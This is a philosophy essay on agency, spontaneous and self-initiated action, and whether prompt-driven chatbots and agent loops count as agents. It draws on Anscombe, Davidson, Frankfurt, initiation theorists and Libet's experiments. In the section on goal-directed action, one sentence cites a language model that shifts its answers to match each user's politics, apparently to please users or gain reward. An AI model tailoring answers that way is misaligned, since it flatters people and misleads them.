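# Spontaneous Action, Goal-Directed Action and the Agency of Prompt-Response Systems

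## Action, agency and the question about prompted systems

Agency, in philosophy, is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing events or producing them. Someone who dives into a pool acts, but someone who slips and falls in does not. A river that washes away a bridge produces an event, but it doesn't act either. Philosophers disagree about what agency requires, and chatbots are a difficult new case. A chatbot such as ChatGPT does nothing until it receives a message, and then it does roughly what the user asked, such as writing a summary.

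It is hard to say whether prompted systems are agents. They do what people ask across an enormous range of requests that nobody listed in advance, as a good assistant does, and a good assistant is an agent. But a thing that does V only when someone prompts it to V can also look like a doorbell with many different chimes. Published views differ. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes such systems as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) discuss his position in *Transforming Agency*, then deny that language models are autonomous agents. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, also rejects claims of agency, partly on the ground that learned, probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterise how the models operate.

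The puzzle involves two properties that are easy to confuse. A *prompt-response system* produces output only when it receives an input. A system satisfies the *prompt conditional*, "if prompted to V, then V", when it does what it is prompted to do, where V stands for any action one can ask for. A dog that sits on command satisfies the conditional for sitting, but it is not a prompt-response system, because it also sits without being told to. A jammed vending machine that hums whenever somebody presses a button responds only to input but never dispenses the item selected. A chatbot has both properties, since it produces output only when prompted and then does what the prompt asks.

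### Action explained through intention

Most philosophers of action start from intentional action, the kind that a person means to do. They owe the starting point largely to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry illustrates it with a burglar. You turn on the light, and the light alerts a burglar you knew nothing about. Anscombe and Davidson count one event here. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar", and because at least one description makes it intentional, alerting the burglar is something you did. Had a falling book hit the switch, no description would have made the event intentional, and nobody would have acted. (Alvin Goldman counts two actions instead of one, with the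 turning-on generating the alerting. For him too, action depends on intentional action.)

Anscombe and Davidson also tied intentional action to reasons. You wanted to see, and you believed that flipping the switch would let you. The want supplies a goal and the belief a means, and together they show what counted in favor of the action from your point of view. Davidson also claimed that the want and the belief *cause* the movement, a claim Anscombe's approach does not share. This was a minority opinion in the early 1960s. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls that he was reacting against a widely accepted doctrine, with roots in Wittgenstein, that a reason cannot cause the action it explains.

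On the resulting *standard view*, agency is the capacity for intentional action, which defenders of the view usually explain as action caused by beliefs, desires and intentions. Later defenders such as Michael Bratman treated intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires, since planning for next month seems to involve more than wanting and believing something. Davidson moved in the same direction. He had expected intending to be easy to understand once he had explained acting with an intention, but he came to think that intending was the hardest of the related notions to understand, and the basic one.

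Causation alone is not enough for intentional action, as Davidson himself pointed out. A climber intends to rid himself of the weight and danger of a man on his rope by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but he has not let go of the man intentionally. So the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", and explaining what that means has been the standard view's most persistent problem.

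On the standard view, whether a machine is an agent depends on whether it has the relevant mental states. Daniel Dennett's approach makes it fairly easy to conclude that machines have them, because it counts attributing beliefs and desires to a system as appropriate if doing so lets people predict its behaviour. Most defenders of the standard view also require inner states that actually represent the world and produce the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have such states.

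### Two rivals: initiation and minimal agency

Nearly everyone agrees that agents initiate their actions. On the standard view, this means that the agent's intentions, or desires together with beliefs, cause the actions. Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe have defended different forms of the *initiation view*, which holds that this explanation leaves out the agent's own contribution. On this view, an agent can start an action for no reason and without having intended it beforehand. Idle finger-drumming looks like an example, though a disputed one. Reasons and intentions may influence what the agent does, even decisively, but agency has its source in the power to start actions, which does not reduce to being moved by reasons and intentions. To explain what starting an action consists in, some defenders posit a basic kind of causation by the agent, distinct from causation by events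 inside the agent, while others appeal to uncaused acts of will.

Another objection to the standard view is that it requires too sophisticated a mind. If beliefs and desires are mental representations (inner states with a content, such as *there is sugar over there*), then a bacterium presumably has none. But a bacterium swims towards sugar, which looks like doing something. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to describe the kind of agency that such simple creatures could have. They gathered definitions from robotics, biology and philosophy and found a common core, "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms", from which they drew three requirements.

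The system must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings without needing an observer to do so. A bacterium does this by making its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The system must also have norms that come from its own way of staying in existence, as sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it. Finally, the system must be the source of its exchange with its surroundings, a condition called *interactional asymmetry*.

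Interactional asymmetry is hard to define. The agent is apparently not always the party that supplies the energy, since gliding to a chosen spot seems as much an action as flapping there, even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird only steers with slight movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt that the order of events is enough to make the distinction, even if statistical evidence shows that changes inside the system precede changes in the interaction. They require the agent *as a whole* to drive the behaviour, so it is not enough for the behaviour to start in an isolated mechanism within the agent. This is presumably why the tremor of a Parkinson's patient is not something the patient does.

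Their final definition of an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. This *minimal agency* involves goals but no representation of goals, and a defender of the standard view can accept it as a more basic kind of agency alongside the intentional kind. A robot would not need beliefs to qualify, but it would need something like a metabolism, and in 2009 the three thought that artificial agents still had a long way to go.

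### Two meanings of "spontaneous", and a separate question about goals

The complaint that chatbots never do anything spontaneously can mean two things, because "spontaneously" has two senses. For defenders of the initiation view, an agent acts spontaneously when it acts for no reason and without prior intent. In ordinary talk, a spontaneous remark is often just one that nobody prompted, and the speaker may have had a good reason for making it.

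The ordinary sense is related to a technical one in the study of language. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a 2026 preprint, calls human speech "stimulus-free", meaning that no identifiable event in the surroundings determines what people say, yet what they say usually fits the occasion. The idea goes back to Descartes, who thought that a machine might utter words when something acted on it but could never arrange them to answer whatever was said in its presence. Noam Chomsky revived it in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to explain speech by outside stimuli. Chomsky objected that "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response". If a visitor looks at a painting and says "Dutch", the behaviourist picks out some Dutch quality of the painting as the stimulus, but would have picked out something else had the visitor said "crooked". The preprint argues that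 language models do not raise this difficulty, because anyone can point to the input before the output appears.

An action can fit either sense without fitting the other. A woman alone in a quiet room decides to phone her brother about their mother's birthday. As far as anyone can tell, nothing outside her triggered the decision, but she has a reason for calling and forms an intention to call before she picks up the phone. A man in a waiting room hears music start and begins to tap his foot. The music obviously triggered the tapping, but he had no reason for it and formed no prior intention to do it. Some philosophers would deny that the tapping is an action at all, but that is a separate dispute.

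Each sense therefore needs its own name. A *spontaneous action* is an action done for no reason and without prior intention. *Self-initiated behaviour* is behaviour that no identifiable outside event triggers, whether or not the agent has a reason for it. The phone call is self-initiated but not spontaneous. The word "identifiable" matters because the woman's decision may well have causes, in her brain or in last week's conversation, and still be self-initiated.

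Whether behaviour has a goal is a separate question from how it starts. *Goal-directed action* is behaviour that occurs because of its expected outcome, and that changes when the outcome's value or the means to it change. The woman will not ring if she learns that her brother has already booked the restaurant, and if his phone is off she will try his wife. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe goal-directedness as a capacity to have goals and to use internal resources to pursue them. They contrast developed forms of agency with a motion-sensitive light switch, which gives only one of a fixed set of responses. The switch turns on the lamp for a cat just as it does for its owner. Adaptation can also help to show *which* goal a system has. The Alignment Forum post *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of a language model that shifts its answers to match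 each user's politics, which suggests that its goal may be to please the user or to collect more reward. Experimenters have run precise tests of this kind on rats by changing what a lever-press is worth to them.

### How a prompt-response system runs

A chatbot's central component is a language model, which is a very large mathematical function. Training fixes the function's numerical settings, or parameters, before anyone chats with it. Barandiaran and Almendros use GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, as their worked example because its release was a turning point and it set the standard that other models followed. Newer models are larger, and many handle images and sound, but the cycle is much the same.

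The software first chops the incoming text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Elephants don't play" becomes five of them: "Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play". Each token has a number, and the model turns these numbers into long lists of further numbers and passes them through 96 successive blocks of calculation. At the end it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, all 50,257 of them, as a candidate for the next position. A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

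$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how adventurous the choice will be. Suppose "chess" scores 5 and "football" scores 3. At a temperature of 1, "chess" is about 7.4 times as likely as "football"; at a temperature of 2, only about 2.7 times. (In practice the software often discards all but the highest-scoring candidates before this step.)

The next step is *sampling*, in which the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text and puts the longer text through the same procedure to get the next one. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. A *call* is one such run, from the arrival of the input to the stop.

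The model does no computation between calls, and a call does not change its parameters. It can seem to remember earlier messages because the chat application sends the whole transcript as input to the next call. (Providers often store intermediate results to save computing, but they could recompute those from the text.) Barandiaran and Almendros compare the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They also suggest an experiment in which a user asks a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. If the number appears nowhere in the text that goes into the next call, the chatbot is not keeping a number. Some recent models write out working that the user never sees, and that text could contain the number.

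Developers usually place a *system prompt* before the user's message. This is a block of standing instructions that might give the chatbot a name, a tone and a list of topics to avoid. The model processes it as more text at the start of the sequence, though training may have given it a strong influence on the output. A system prompt normally has no effect until a message arrives and the application calls the model.

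An *agent loop* is an ordinary program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model outputs and feeds the results back as new input. Suppose a programmer asks the model to fix a bug. The model first outputs a command to open a file. The program opens the file, adds its contents to the model's input and calls the model again. The model then outputs an edit, followed by a command to run the tests and, when a test fails, another edit. The loop ends when the model outputs a closing message instead of a command. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code works this way, gathering context, acting and checking the results, and it can call the model many times in response to one request.

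Inside such a loop, most inputs come from files and test results rather than from a person. A person usually makes the initial request and sets the goal, though a timer or a camera can also start a loop. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, the humans operating AI agents mostly specify what the agents are to achieve, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and leave them to work out sub-goals and plans. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that looping moves a language model some way towards interactional asymmetry, since its outputs alter the inputs it receives next. Perrier (2025) is more sceptical and argues that language-model agents remain stateless even with external memory and tools.

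### The argument

All this gives the doorbell reading of the chatbot a more exact form. The demand that an agent initiate its actions comes in its strongest version from the initiation view, although milder versions command wide agreement. The claim about prompts comes from the way the systems run. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* makes that claim for bare language models, which do not appear to generate anything unless they receive an input, and extends it to agent loops, however many steps separate the last action from the user's request. Put together, they yield a short argument:

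1. Agency requires initiating action.
2. A prompt sets off every output of a prompted system.
3. So a prompted system has no agency.

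## Drumming the fingers and picking a can: acting without intention or reason

The premise that agency requires initiating action is less obvious once we ask what initiating an action consists in. On the standard view, an agent initiates an action when their mental states cause it. Defenders of the initiation view think people sometimes act without the relevant desires or intentions, which would be a problem for the standard view. Suppose a woman drums her fingers on the table while reading a letter and doesn't notice. An hour later, she takes one of many identical soup cans from a supermarket shelf.

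### Drumming without noticing

Philosophers call acts like the drumming *sub-intentional*, a term from Brian O'Shaughnessy, who gives them a chapter in *The Will* (2008, first published in 1980). A sub-intentional act is not intentional under any description, unlike alerting the burglar, which was intentional under another description. The woman doesn't intend to drum, make a noise or pass the time.

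O'Shaughnessy describes a stray impulse that sets a man's left foot tapping while his mind is deeply absorbed in something else. People usually see a thing *as* something, such as a foot or a shoe, but the absorbed man has no thought of his foot at all, so it needs explaining how the impulse moves that foot in particular. O'Shaughnessy answers that bodily feeling, together with a lasting image of one's own body, makes the limb available for moving without any concept. He infers that moving one's body at will is much more primitive than thinking, and closer to hunger or thirst. He also thinks that whether a movement is willed depends on conditionals such as "if he decides at this instant to stop, it stops". That conditional is true of the woman at the table as soon as someone points out what she is doing, but not of a patient with a tremor.

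Harry Frankfurt's article "The Problem of Action" (1978) allows for such cases because it explains action without mentioning intention. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* quote his statement of the problem, which is to explain the contrast between what an agent does and "what merely happens to him". Frankfurt thought the difference lies in whether the agent *guides* the movement while it is going on, and that philosophers were wrong to look for it in earlier events. Guided behaviour adjusts when something would otherwise throw it off course. A driver coasting downhill, happy with his speed and direction, may not touch the controls for a minute, but he is still guiding the car because he would brake or steer if he had to. Some purposeful adjustments are not the person's own. When pupils widen in dim light, for example, a mechanism in the eye does the adjusting.

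If someone slides a magazine under the woman's hand, her fingers will probably adapt to the new surface and keep their rhythm. That looks like guidance, but it's unclear whether *she* is guiding them or some mechanism in her is, as with the pupils. Frankfurt's account doesn't give a sharp way of telling, and absent-minded behaviour is where a sharp test would be most useful. Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, separates "sub-actional" behaviour from proper actions by how they feel to the person, so where to draw the line is unsettled even among people who look closely at small movements.

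In Frankfurt's best-known example, a spider's legs move as it walks across the ground, and then a child ties strings to them and makes them move in exactly the same way. The spider is the agent of the first movements but not the second. According to the notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, Frankfurt claims that this is the same contrast as between a person raising her arm and somebody else lifting it for her. If it is, and spiders have no intentions, then the human contrast can't consist in the presence of an intention.

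*Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, from the same lecture course, questions whether spiders lack intentions, using the example of *Portia labiata*, a spider from the Philippines that stalks other spiders. But it also cites Buehler's 2019 judgement that spiders control their movements flexibly and very likely lack intentions involving concepts. The example of the drumming woman makes Frankfurt's point less dependent on facts about spiders, because she certainly has intentions in general, but none of them is involved in her drumming.

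In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2022) gives the human examples of scratching an itch absent-mindedly and fiddling with one's jewellery. She thinks that these are actions and that they are due to the agent, "even if they are not intended, or even wanted". She thinks most theorists have confused the claim that an agent produces an effect with the claim that the agent's mental states produce it. On her view, an agent *has* a body and controls it. Having a body in this sense probably requires some mental capacities, but it doesn't follow that a mental state is directly involved every time the agent exercises control.

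According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the standard view usually respond to examples of skilled or habitual action by saying that stored motor routines run automatically in the service of the agent's goals. This works well for a driver changing gear on the way home, since she intends to get home and changing gear is part of doing so. It works less well for drumming, which doesn't help the woman read her letter. Defenders must then either deny that the drumming is an action or find some simpler mental cause for it.

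### Taking one can of many

If someone asks the woman at the table "Why are you drumming?", she will say "Was I?" If someone asks her in the supermarket "Why that can?", she will say "No particular reason." For Anscombe, these are different kinds of reply. On her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The reply "I didn't know I was doing that" shows that the question does not apply. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, gives the example of a man who sprays his lawn with grass killer, believing it is weed killer. He intentionally sprays the lawn, but he doesn't intentionally spray it with grass killer. The question also doesn't apply to the jerk a body sometimes gives on the edge of sleep.

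"For no particular reason", on the other hand, is an answer. Anscombe says in *Intention* that it does not refuse the question application. Her comparison is with asking how much money someone has in his pocket. The answer "None" doesn't show that there was something wrong with the question. If so, one can act intentionally without acting for a reason, and Singh reads her this way. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to her the view that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are the same thing, and Singh grants that his reading may be controversial. The remark about the pocket is hard to square with the other one.)

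O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison fails. Zero is an amount of money, so "None" is one of the answers that "How much?" invites. But "Why are you raising your hand?" invites answers such as "to stretch" or "to catch my friend's eye", and "No reason" corrects the questioner's assumption that there is an answer of this sort. O'Brien still agrees with Anscombe that some intentional actions are done for no reason. Her own example is someone who drums her fingers very idly but intentionally. The drummer controls what she is doing and knows what it is in the way agents usually do, but she sees nothing in particular to recommend it.

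The woman in the supermarket differs from both drummers because she wants soup, which gives her a reason to take a can. She probably intended to buy one before she reached the shelf, but she has no reason to take this can *rather than* the one beside it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this *picking* in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when their preferences determine what they take, and they pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives.

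A picking situation requires more than indifference between the options. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit describes a guest offered a bowl of candies that he takes to be identical. He may take at most one, so he can't empty the bowl, and he prefers one to none, so he has a reason not to walk away. Leibniz had argued that choice needs a reason, and concluded that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". Ullmann-Margalit accepts this if choosing means choosing for a reason. But people do take a candy, unlike Buridan's ass, which in philosophical legend starves between two equally good piles of hay.

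Picking is common because a buyer's reasons can be symmetrical even when the goods differ. Pettigrew, in a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays *Normal Rationality*, points out that the known differences between two goods may be irrelevant to their value, or the buyer may not know what the differences are. People also learn to avoid picking by making a *second-order decision*, a decision about how to decide. A shopper might resolve always to take the left-hand can. Her rule then gives her a reason to take that can, though she still doesn't like it any better than the one on the right. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from tossing a coin, acting on a hunch, and giving in to a brute desire for one of the options.

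An action done for no reason can still have a cause. Shoppers faced with rows of the same product mostly take from the middle rows, and few would mention the can's position if asked why they took that one. Neuroscientists have also looked for causes that are not reasons, by measuring brain activity before arbitrary choices.

### Kicking the door

A man who has just lost an argument kicks the door. He knows he is kicking it and means to, but he doesn't think that kicking will open the door, punish anyone or calm him down. Rosalind Hursthouse called such actions *arational* in a 1991 article. They are intentional, but the agent doesn't do them for a reason and wouldn't do them if he were not in the grip of an emotion. Scarantino and Nielsen, in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, add the example of someone who gouges out the eyes in a hated person's photograph.

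Hursthouse aimed the cases at the belief-desire model. On that model, the man must want something and believe that kicking the door will bring it about, but there seems to be nothing he wants to bring about. Humeans, who defend the model, answer that he wants to kick the door and believes that what he is doing is a way of kicking it. That gives him a desire and a belief, but it doesn't explain why kicking the door appealed to him. Scarantino and Nielsen reject the Humean answer and argue that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing emotional actions. One might also say that he kicks the door to express how badly he has been treated. He would then be acting for a reason, though still not as a means to anything further.

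The examples lack different things:

| Example | Intention | Reason | Further purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drumming unnoticed | None, under any description | None | None |
| Drumming idly but knowingly | To drum, at least while doing it | None | None |
| Taking one of several identical cans | To take a can | For taking a can, but not for taking this one | To have soup |
| Kicking the door in anger | To kick the door | None, according to Hursthouse | None |

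Both kinds of drumming fit the definition of a spontaneous action, if the unnoticed kind is an action at all. When a shopper picks a can, only taking that can rather than another fits. The kick fits if the man didn't plan it, but it is a poor example of an action that starts with the agent alone, because his anger so obviously set it off.

### From idle actions to a power of starting

How does one get from drummed fingers to a special power? Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

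1. People sometimes act for no reason and without a prior intention.
2. The agent initiates such an action. Otherwise it would merely happen to her, as a tremor does.
3. Since she has no reason and no prior intention, her initiating it can't consist in their causing it.
4. Initiating an action is the same thing whether the action is idle or well considered.
5. So initiating never consists in causation by reasons or intentions, even when the agent has plenty of both.
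6. The source of agency is therefore a power to initiate, which doesn't reduce to being moved by reasons or intentions.

Defenders of the initiation view use the idle cases like a controlled experiment. They remove the reasons and the prior intention, observe that action remains, and conclude that agency must lie in whatever is left. They also go further than this argument supports, rejecting any account of agency on which states and events inside the agent cause the action. They offer different alternatives to such accounts.

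Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann appeal to *volitions*, which are acts of will. When a woman raises her arm, a volition causes the arm to go up, and this makes its rising an action. Nothing causes the volition. It is an act by its own nature, so it doesn't need the right kind of cause to be one. Ginet says that such a mental act has a distinctive feel, as if the person were directly producing it. McCann stresses that a volition is intentional in itself, since nobody decides something by accident.

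Timothy O'Connor holds that the agent is the cause. Causes are usually events, such as a spark or the onset of a craving, but he thinks a person, a thing that lasts through time, can also be a cause. On his view, her causing something doesn't consist in any event inside her causing it.

E. J. Lowe treats the will as a spontaneous power. Salt needs water to trigger its power to dissolve, whereas nothing triggers a radium atom's power to decay. Similarly, nothing causes an agent to exercise her will, but unlike the atom, she can exercise this power in the light of reasons and can also hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lowe alongside both the volition theorists and the agent-causation theorists, and his view takes something from each.

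Steward's account is similar, though she develops it by considering animals. On the view she sketches, an agent has the power to settle such things as how and when it moves. If water temperature, acidity and a few other factors fix where a paramecium goes, then nothing is left for this single-celled creature to settle, and she suggests that it would belong with robots and self-driving cars. A cow wandering across a field may be different. Its instincts limit what it can do, but perhaps it need not have moved in just that way at just that time, even given everything that had happened before.

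### Looking for a small desire or intention

Alfred Mele, who defends the standard view, and Randolph Clarke are among the initiation view's chief critics. One way to resist the argument is to say that the agents in the idle cases do have intentions. The standard view requires an intention, but the agent need not have formed it in advance. O'Brien's knowing drummer may well have an intention to drum that arises just as she starts and that keeps her fingers moving. Step 3 leaves out this possibility by moving from "no *prior* intention" to "no intention that could be the cause".

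An initiation theorist will ask where that intention came from. If the drummer formed it, then forming it was something she did and had to initiate, which raises the question of whether she first had to intend to form it. Mele answers that people acquire many intentions without deciding anything, as when someone reaches his office in the morning and unlocks the door out of habit. When people do decide, they intend beforehand to settle the question. For example, a man wondering whether to take the train or the car intends to make up his mind, and then decides on the train. According to Mele, the man makes a decision intentionally, and deciding on *the train* is the particular form it takes, so he needn't have intended in advance to decide on the train.

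This accounts for the soup case. The woman intends to take a can, and she carries out that intention by taking this one. The event is intentional under the description "taking a can of soup", which is all the standard view requires. She has no further intention about this can in particular, and she needs none. Something must still lead her to one can rather than another, but a slight bias towards the middle of the shelf would be enough. Picking therefore supports the initiation view less than it first seems to.

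Mele has more trouble with unnoticed drumming, because it is hard to believe that the woman intends anything about her fingers. But perhaps she has a faint desire or urge to move them. O'Shaughnessy, who made sub-intentional acts famous, thought so. His glossary describes an act of moving the body as the effect of what he calls an *act-desire*, so he did not regard sub-intentional acts as uncaused. He believed in acts of will, but thought that they had causes too.

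It is unclear whether the urge is really there or whether philosophers posit it to save the theory. Steward says that the agent of such an act may not even want to perform it. Carruthers (2025) argues in *Illusions of Intentionality* that large parts of human action, including habitual, skilled and directly emotion-caused action, are not intentional, but that people explain them so smoothly in terms of beliefs and desires, even in their own case, that they don't notice. "She must have wanted to drum" could be one of these explanations. It would be more informative if the urge had effects besides the drumming, for example if the woman drummed faster when the letter was slow to come to the point and felt restless when somebody held her hand still. Without such signs, saying that she had an urge to drum would add little to saying that she drummed.

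Even if people drum their fingers because of a genuine urge, the urge doesn't give them a reason to drum in the way that wanting to see gives them a reason to turn on the light. And if they have no intention, the drumming isn't intentional under any description. So a defender of the standard view who relies on urges can still say that mental states cause actions, but must give up the claim that every action derives from an intentional one. The alternative is to treat the standard view as an account of one central kind of agency and explain the rest with something simpler.

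That move also blocks step 4, since starting to drum and starting a carefully planned journey need not involve the same power. The initiation theorist can fairly reply that the woman *does* both. But Frankfurt can say what they have in common without mentioning starts, since she may guide both. Bianchi's *On Action and Integration* reports another candidate from John Hyman, who holds that a human action results from the integrated working of a person's cognitive and motor systems, with no appeal to intention, the will or a power to choose. Bianchi doubts that this is right. Still, the argument needs the special power to be the only candidate left once reasons and intentions are gone, and guidance and integration are candidates too.

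### What makes an uncaused act hers?

Suppose, though, that an action does begin with an uncaused volition. The woman has the volition in the sense that it occurs in her, but things she doesn't do, such as hiccups, also occur in her. Clarke objects that Ginet and McCann fail to explain what her control over the volition consists in, and O'Connor agrees, though he opposes the standard view. Both complain that on Ginet and McCann's account the agent is merely the subject or bearer of her volitions.

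Ginet and McCann can answer that the objection assumes what they deny. On their view, something would have to be added to a hiccup to make it an act, but a volition is already an act, and there is no further analysis of what makes it one. They give the same answer to Gilbert Ryle's charge that each act of will would need another act of will behind it. This seems right as an answer to Ryle, because the regress only starts if volitions need the same analysis as arm movements. It is less satisfying as an answer to Clarke, because although every explanation stops somewhere, this one stops at the very thing that needed explaining. And if volitions are brain events, as most philosophers now assume, then an uncaused volition would be an uncaused brain event, and neuroscience gives no sign of those.

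Uncaused volitions also make it hard to see how reasons explain action. Davidson raised this kind of question in 1963. Suppose a woman has two reasons to phone her brother, that it is his birthday and that he owes her money, but she calls for only one of them. On the standard view, the reason she acts on is the one that causes the call. Ginet replies that her intention determines which reason she acts on, because as she calls she intends to satisfy one desire and not the other. This is a respectable answer, but it leaves open why the intention should explain the call if it plays no part in causing it.

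O'Connor escapes the complaint about ownership, since on his view the agent herself does the causing. But his view faces a problem about timing that C. D. Broad raised in 1952. Suppose the woman has been sitting at the table since ten o'clock and starts to drum at four minutes past. If an event caused the drumming, we could explain the timing by finding what happened just before. But the woman was there all along, so it is unclear how she could explain why the drumming started then. O'Connor can reply that reasons make an agent more or less likely to act at a given time without making her do so. But the woman has no reason to drum, so this reply is unavailable in the very cases that were supposed to show the agent's power to cause actions in its purest form.

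Clarke has a more general worry about treating things as causes. A magnet attracts a nail in virtue of being magnetised, so the cause seems to be the magnet's being magnetised. An agent likewise has her powers in virtue of her properties, so causation by the agent seems to collapse into causation by states and events involving her, which is the standard view. Lowe holds the reverse: things cause changes by exercising their powers, and talk of events as causes is shorthand for this. His view preserves causation by things but extends it to magnets and rivers, so it can no longer distinguish agents from other things. Lowe then has to base agency on the special character of the will.

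And is the exercise of such a will anything more than chance? Imagine the woman's morning happening twice, with every desire, thought and brain state the same up to four minutes past ten. The first time she starts to drum, and the second time she doesn't. Since nothing about her differed beforehand, it looks like luck which of the two occurred. The radium atom, Lowe's model of a power that needs no trigger, makes the worry vivid, because its decay is the standard example of a chance event and no one thinks that the atom is in control. (People who discuss whether a chatbot chooses its words when software draws them at random face a relative of this problem.)

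Initiation theorists answer that "caused" and "by chance" are not the only possibilities. An event happens by chance when nothing settles it, but here the agent settles it. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the idea with raising an arm. Whether the arm goes up must be *up to me*, which takes more than a source of movement inside my body. I must have the power to raise it and the power not to. This distinguishes a person from a radium atom, which has no power to refrain. But the woman had both powers on both mornings, so having them doesn't explain how she controlled which way things went. Steward acknowledges that much more needs to be said about how something can come about neither because earlier events determined it nor by chance.

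Idle actions such as drumming the fingers are therefore strong evidence against the standard view's claim that every action is intentional under some description, but much weaker evidence for an irreducible power to start actions. Someone could accept that drumming is an action and explain it by guidance or an urge instead. The first premise about agency would then still be true, but only in the mild form that nearly everyone accepts.

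A person can initiate an action, even in the strong sense, when prompted. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, somebody offers the guest a bowl of candies. He would not have reached out his hand without the offer, but it doesn't determine which candy he takes, or whether he takes one. Ginet, O'Connor or Lowe could say that he initiates the taking in their full sense. To show that he didn't, one would have to show that the offer and the state he was in together determined what he did.

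## Moving a finger when the urge comes: experiments on self-initiated action

Neuroscientists who study how people start actions in the laboratory need a person wired to a recorder to make many similar movements. They can't wait for these movements to happen unprompted, so they ask the person to move. In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers asked participants to move spontaneously.

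### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that when people move at their own pace, the voltage at the scalp slowly becomes more negative before the movement, sometimes for a second or more. This build-up is called the *readiness potential*. It is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers record many movements, align the recordings to the moment of movement and average them.

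In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues investigated whether the build-up begins before people are aware of wanting to move. They tested six college students, one of whom gave mostly unusable recordings. Each student watched a spot of light travel around a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. She let it complete one turn and then flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. Electrodes on her forearm detected the start of muscle activity. A few seconds later, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

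The experimenters told the students "to let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning or concentrating on when to act. They also tried to exclude outside triggers. A student who blinked had to wait for the spot to go round at least once more before moving, in case the need to blink triggered the movement.

Each series consisted of 40 movements and gave one averaged readiness potential. In most series in which the students reported no planning, the main build-up began about 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active, though in five unplanned series it began only about 270 milliseconds before. In series with some planning, it began about 1,025 milliseconds before. *Volition and the Brain*, a retrospective on the study, gives a single average of 635 milliseconds. The students timed the urge at only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity, so in the typical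 unplanned series the build-up began roughly 350 milliseconds before the urge.

To check how well people can time their own urges, the experimenters had the students time weak pulses to the skin. On average, the students placed these about 50 milliseconds too early. If they misjudged their urges by the same amount, the urges came later than reported and the gap was wider. The students also tended to report earlier urges in sessions where they had first practised timing the movement. That difference was about 50 milliseconds and could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the reports as exact.

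Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain usually begins to initiate a spontaneous act before the person is aware of intending it. The person might still consciously veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds, and students reported suppressing some urges. Libet and colleagues applied this conclusion to quick, unplanned acts and allowed that people might initiate acts consciously when they deliberate first.

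### A request to be spontaneous

Most of the debate about this experiment has concerned free will, but the instruction also raises a separate question about agency. The students had agreed to move once in every trial without planning when, so their unplanned movements carried out a request. A student who never moved would have failed to follow the instructions, and so would one who always moved as the spot passed twelve for the second time.

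The students could follow the instruction to "be spontaneous", though it sounds impossible, because it settled in advance that they would move and left the timing open.

Mele calls an intention to fly to Brussels in three days *distal* and an intention to click "save" now *proximal*. He says that Libet studied proximal intentions in particular. But a student who accepts the instruction also forms a distal intention to flex her wrist at some point in each trial. More fully, this is a *conditional intention*, one formed in advance to do something if a stated condition arises. In this case, she intends to flex when the urge comes.

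This earlier intention seems to make the flexing intentional under the description "flexing my wrist, as they asked". The student knows what she is doing and means to do it, and she would stop if the experimenter ended the session. But the earlier intention must also lead to the movement in the right way. If the thought of forty trials made her so tense that her hand jerked, she would be like the climber whose intention loosened his grip, and she wouldn't have flexed intentionally. Normally, an urge comes and she goes along with it as planned. The fact that some urges are suppressed suggests that having an urge isn't yet deciding to move.

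Mele once took part in such an experiment and recalls having just three things to do: watch the clock to catch his first awareness of something like an urge, decision or intention to flex, then flex, then make his report. Whether to flex was no longer in question. His account of picking applies here too, since a participant who intends to flex at some moment carries out that intention by flexing at a particular one. *On Reporting the Onset* describes such movements as made "for no reason or purpose and with no consequences". That is too strong, because the participant has a reason to move, having agreed to, though she has no reason to move now rather than two seconds later.

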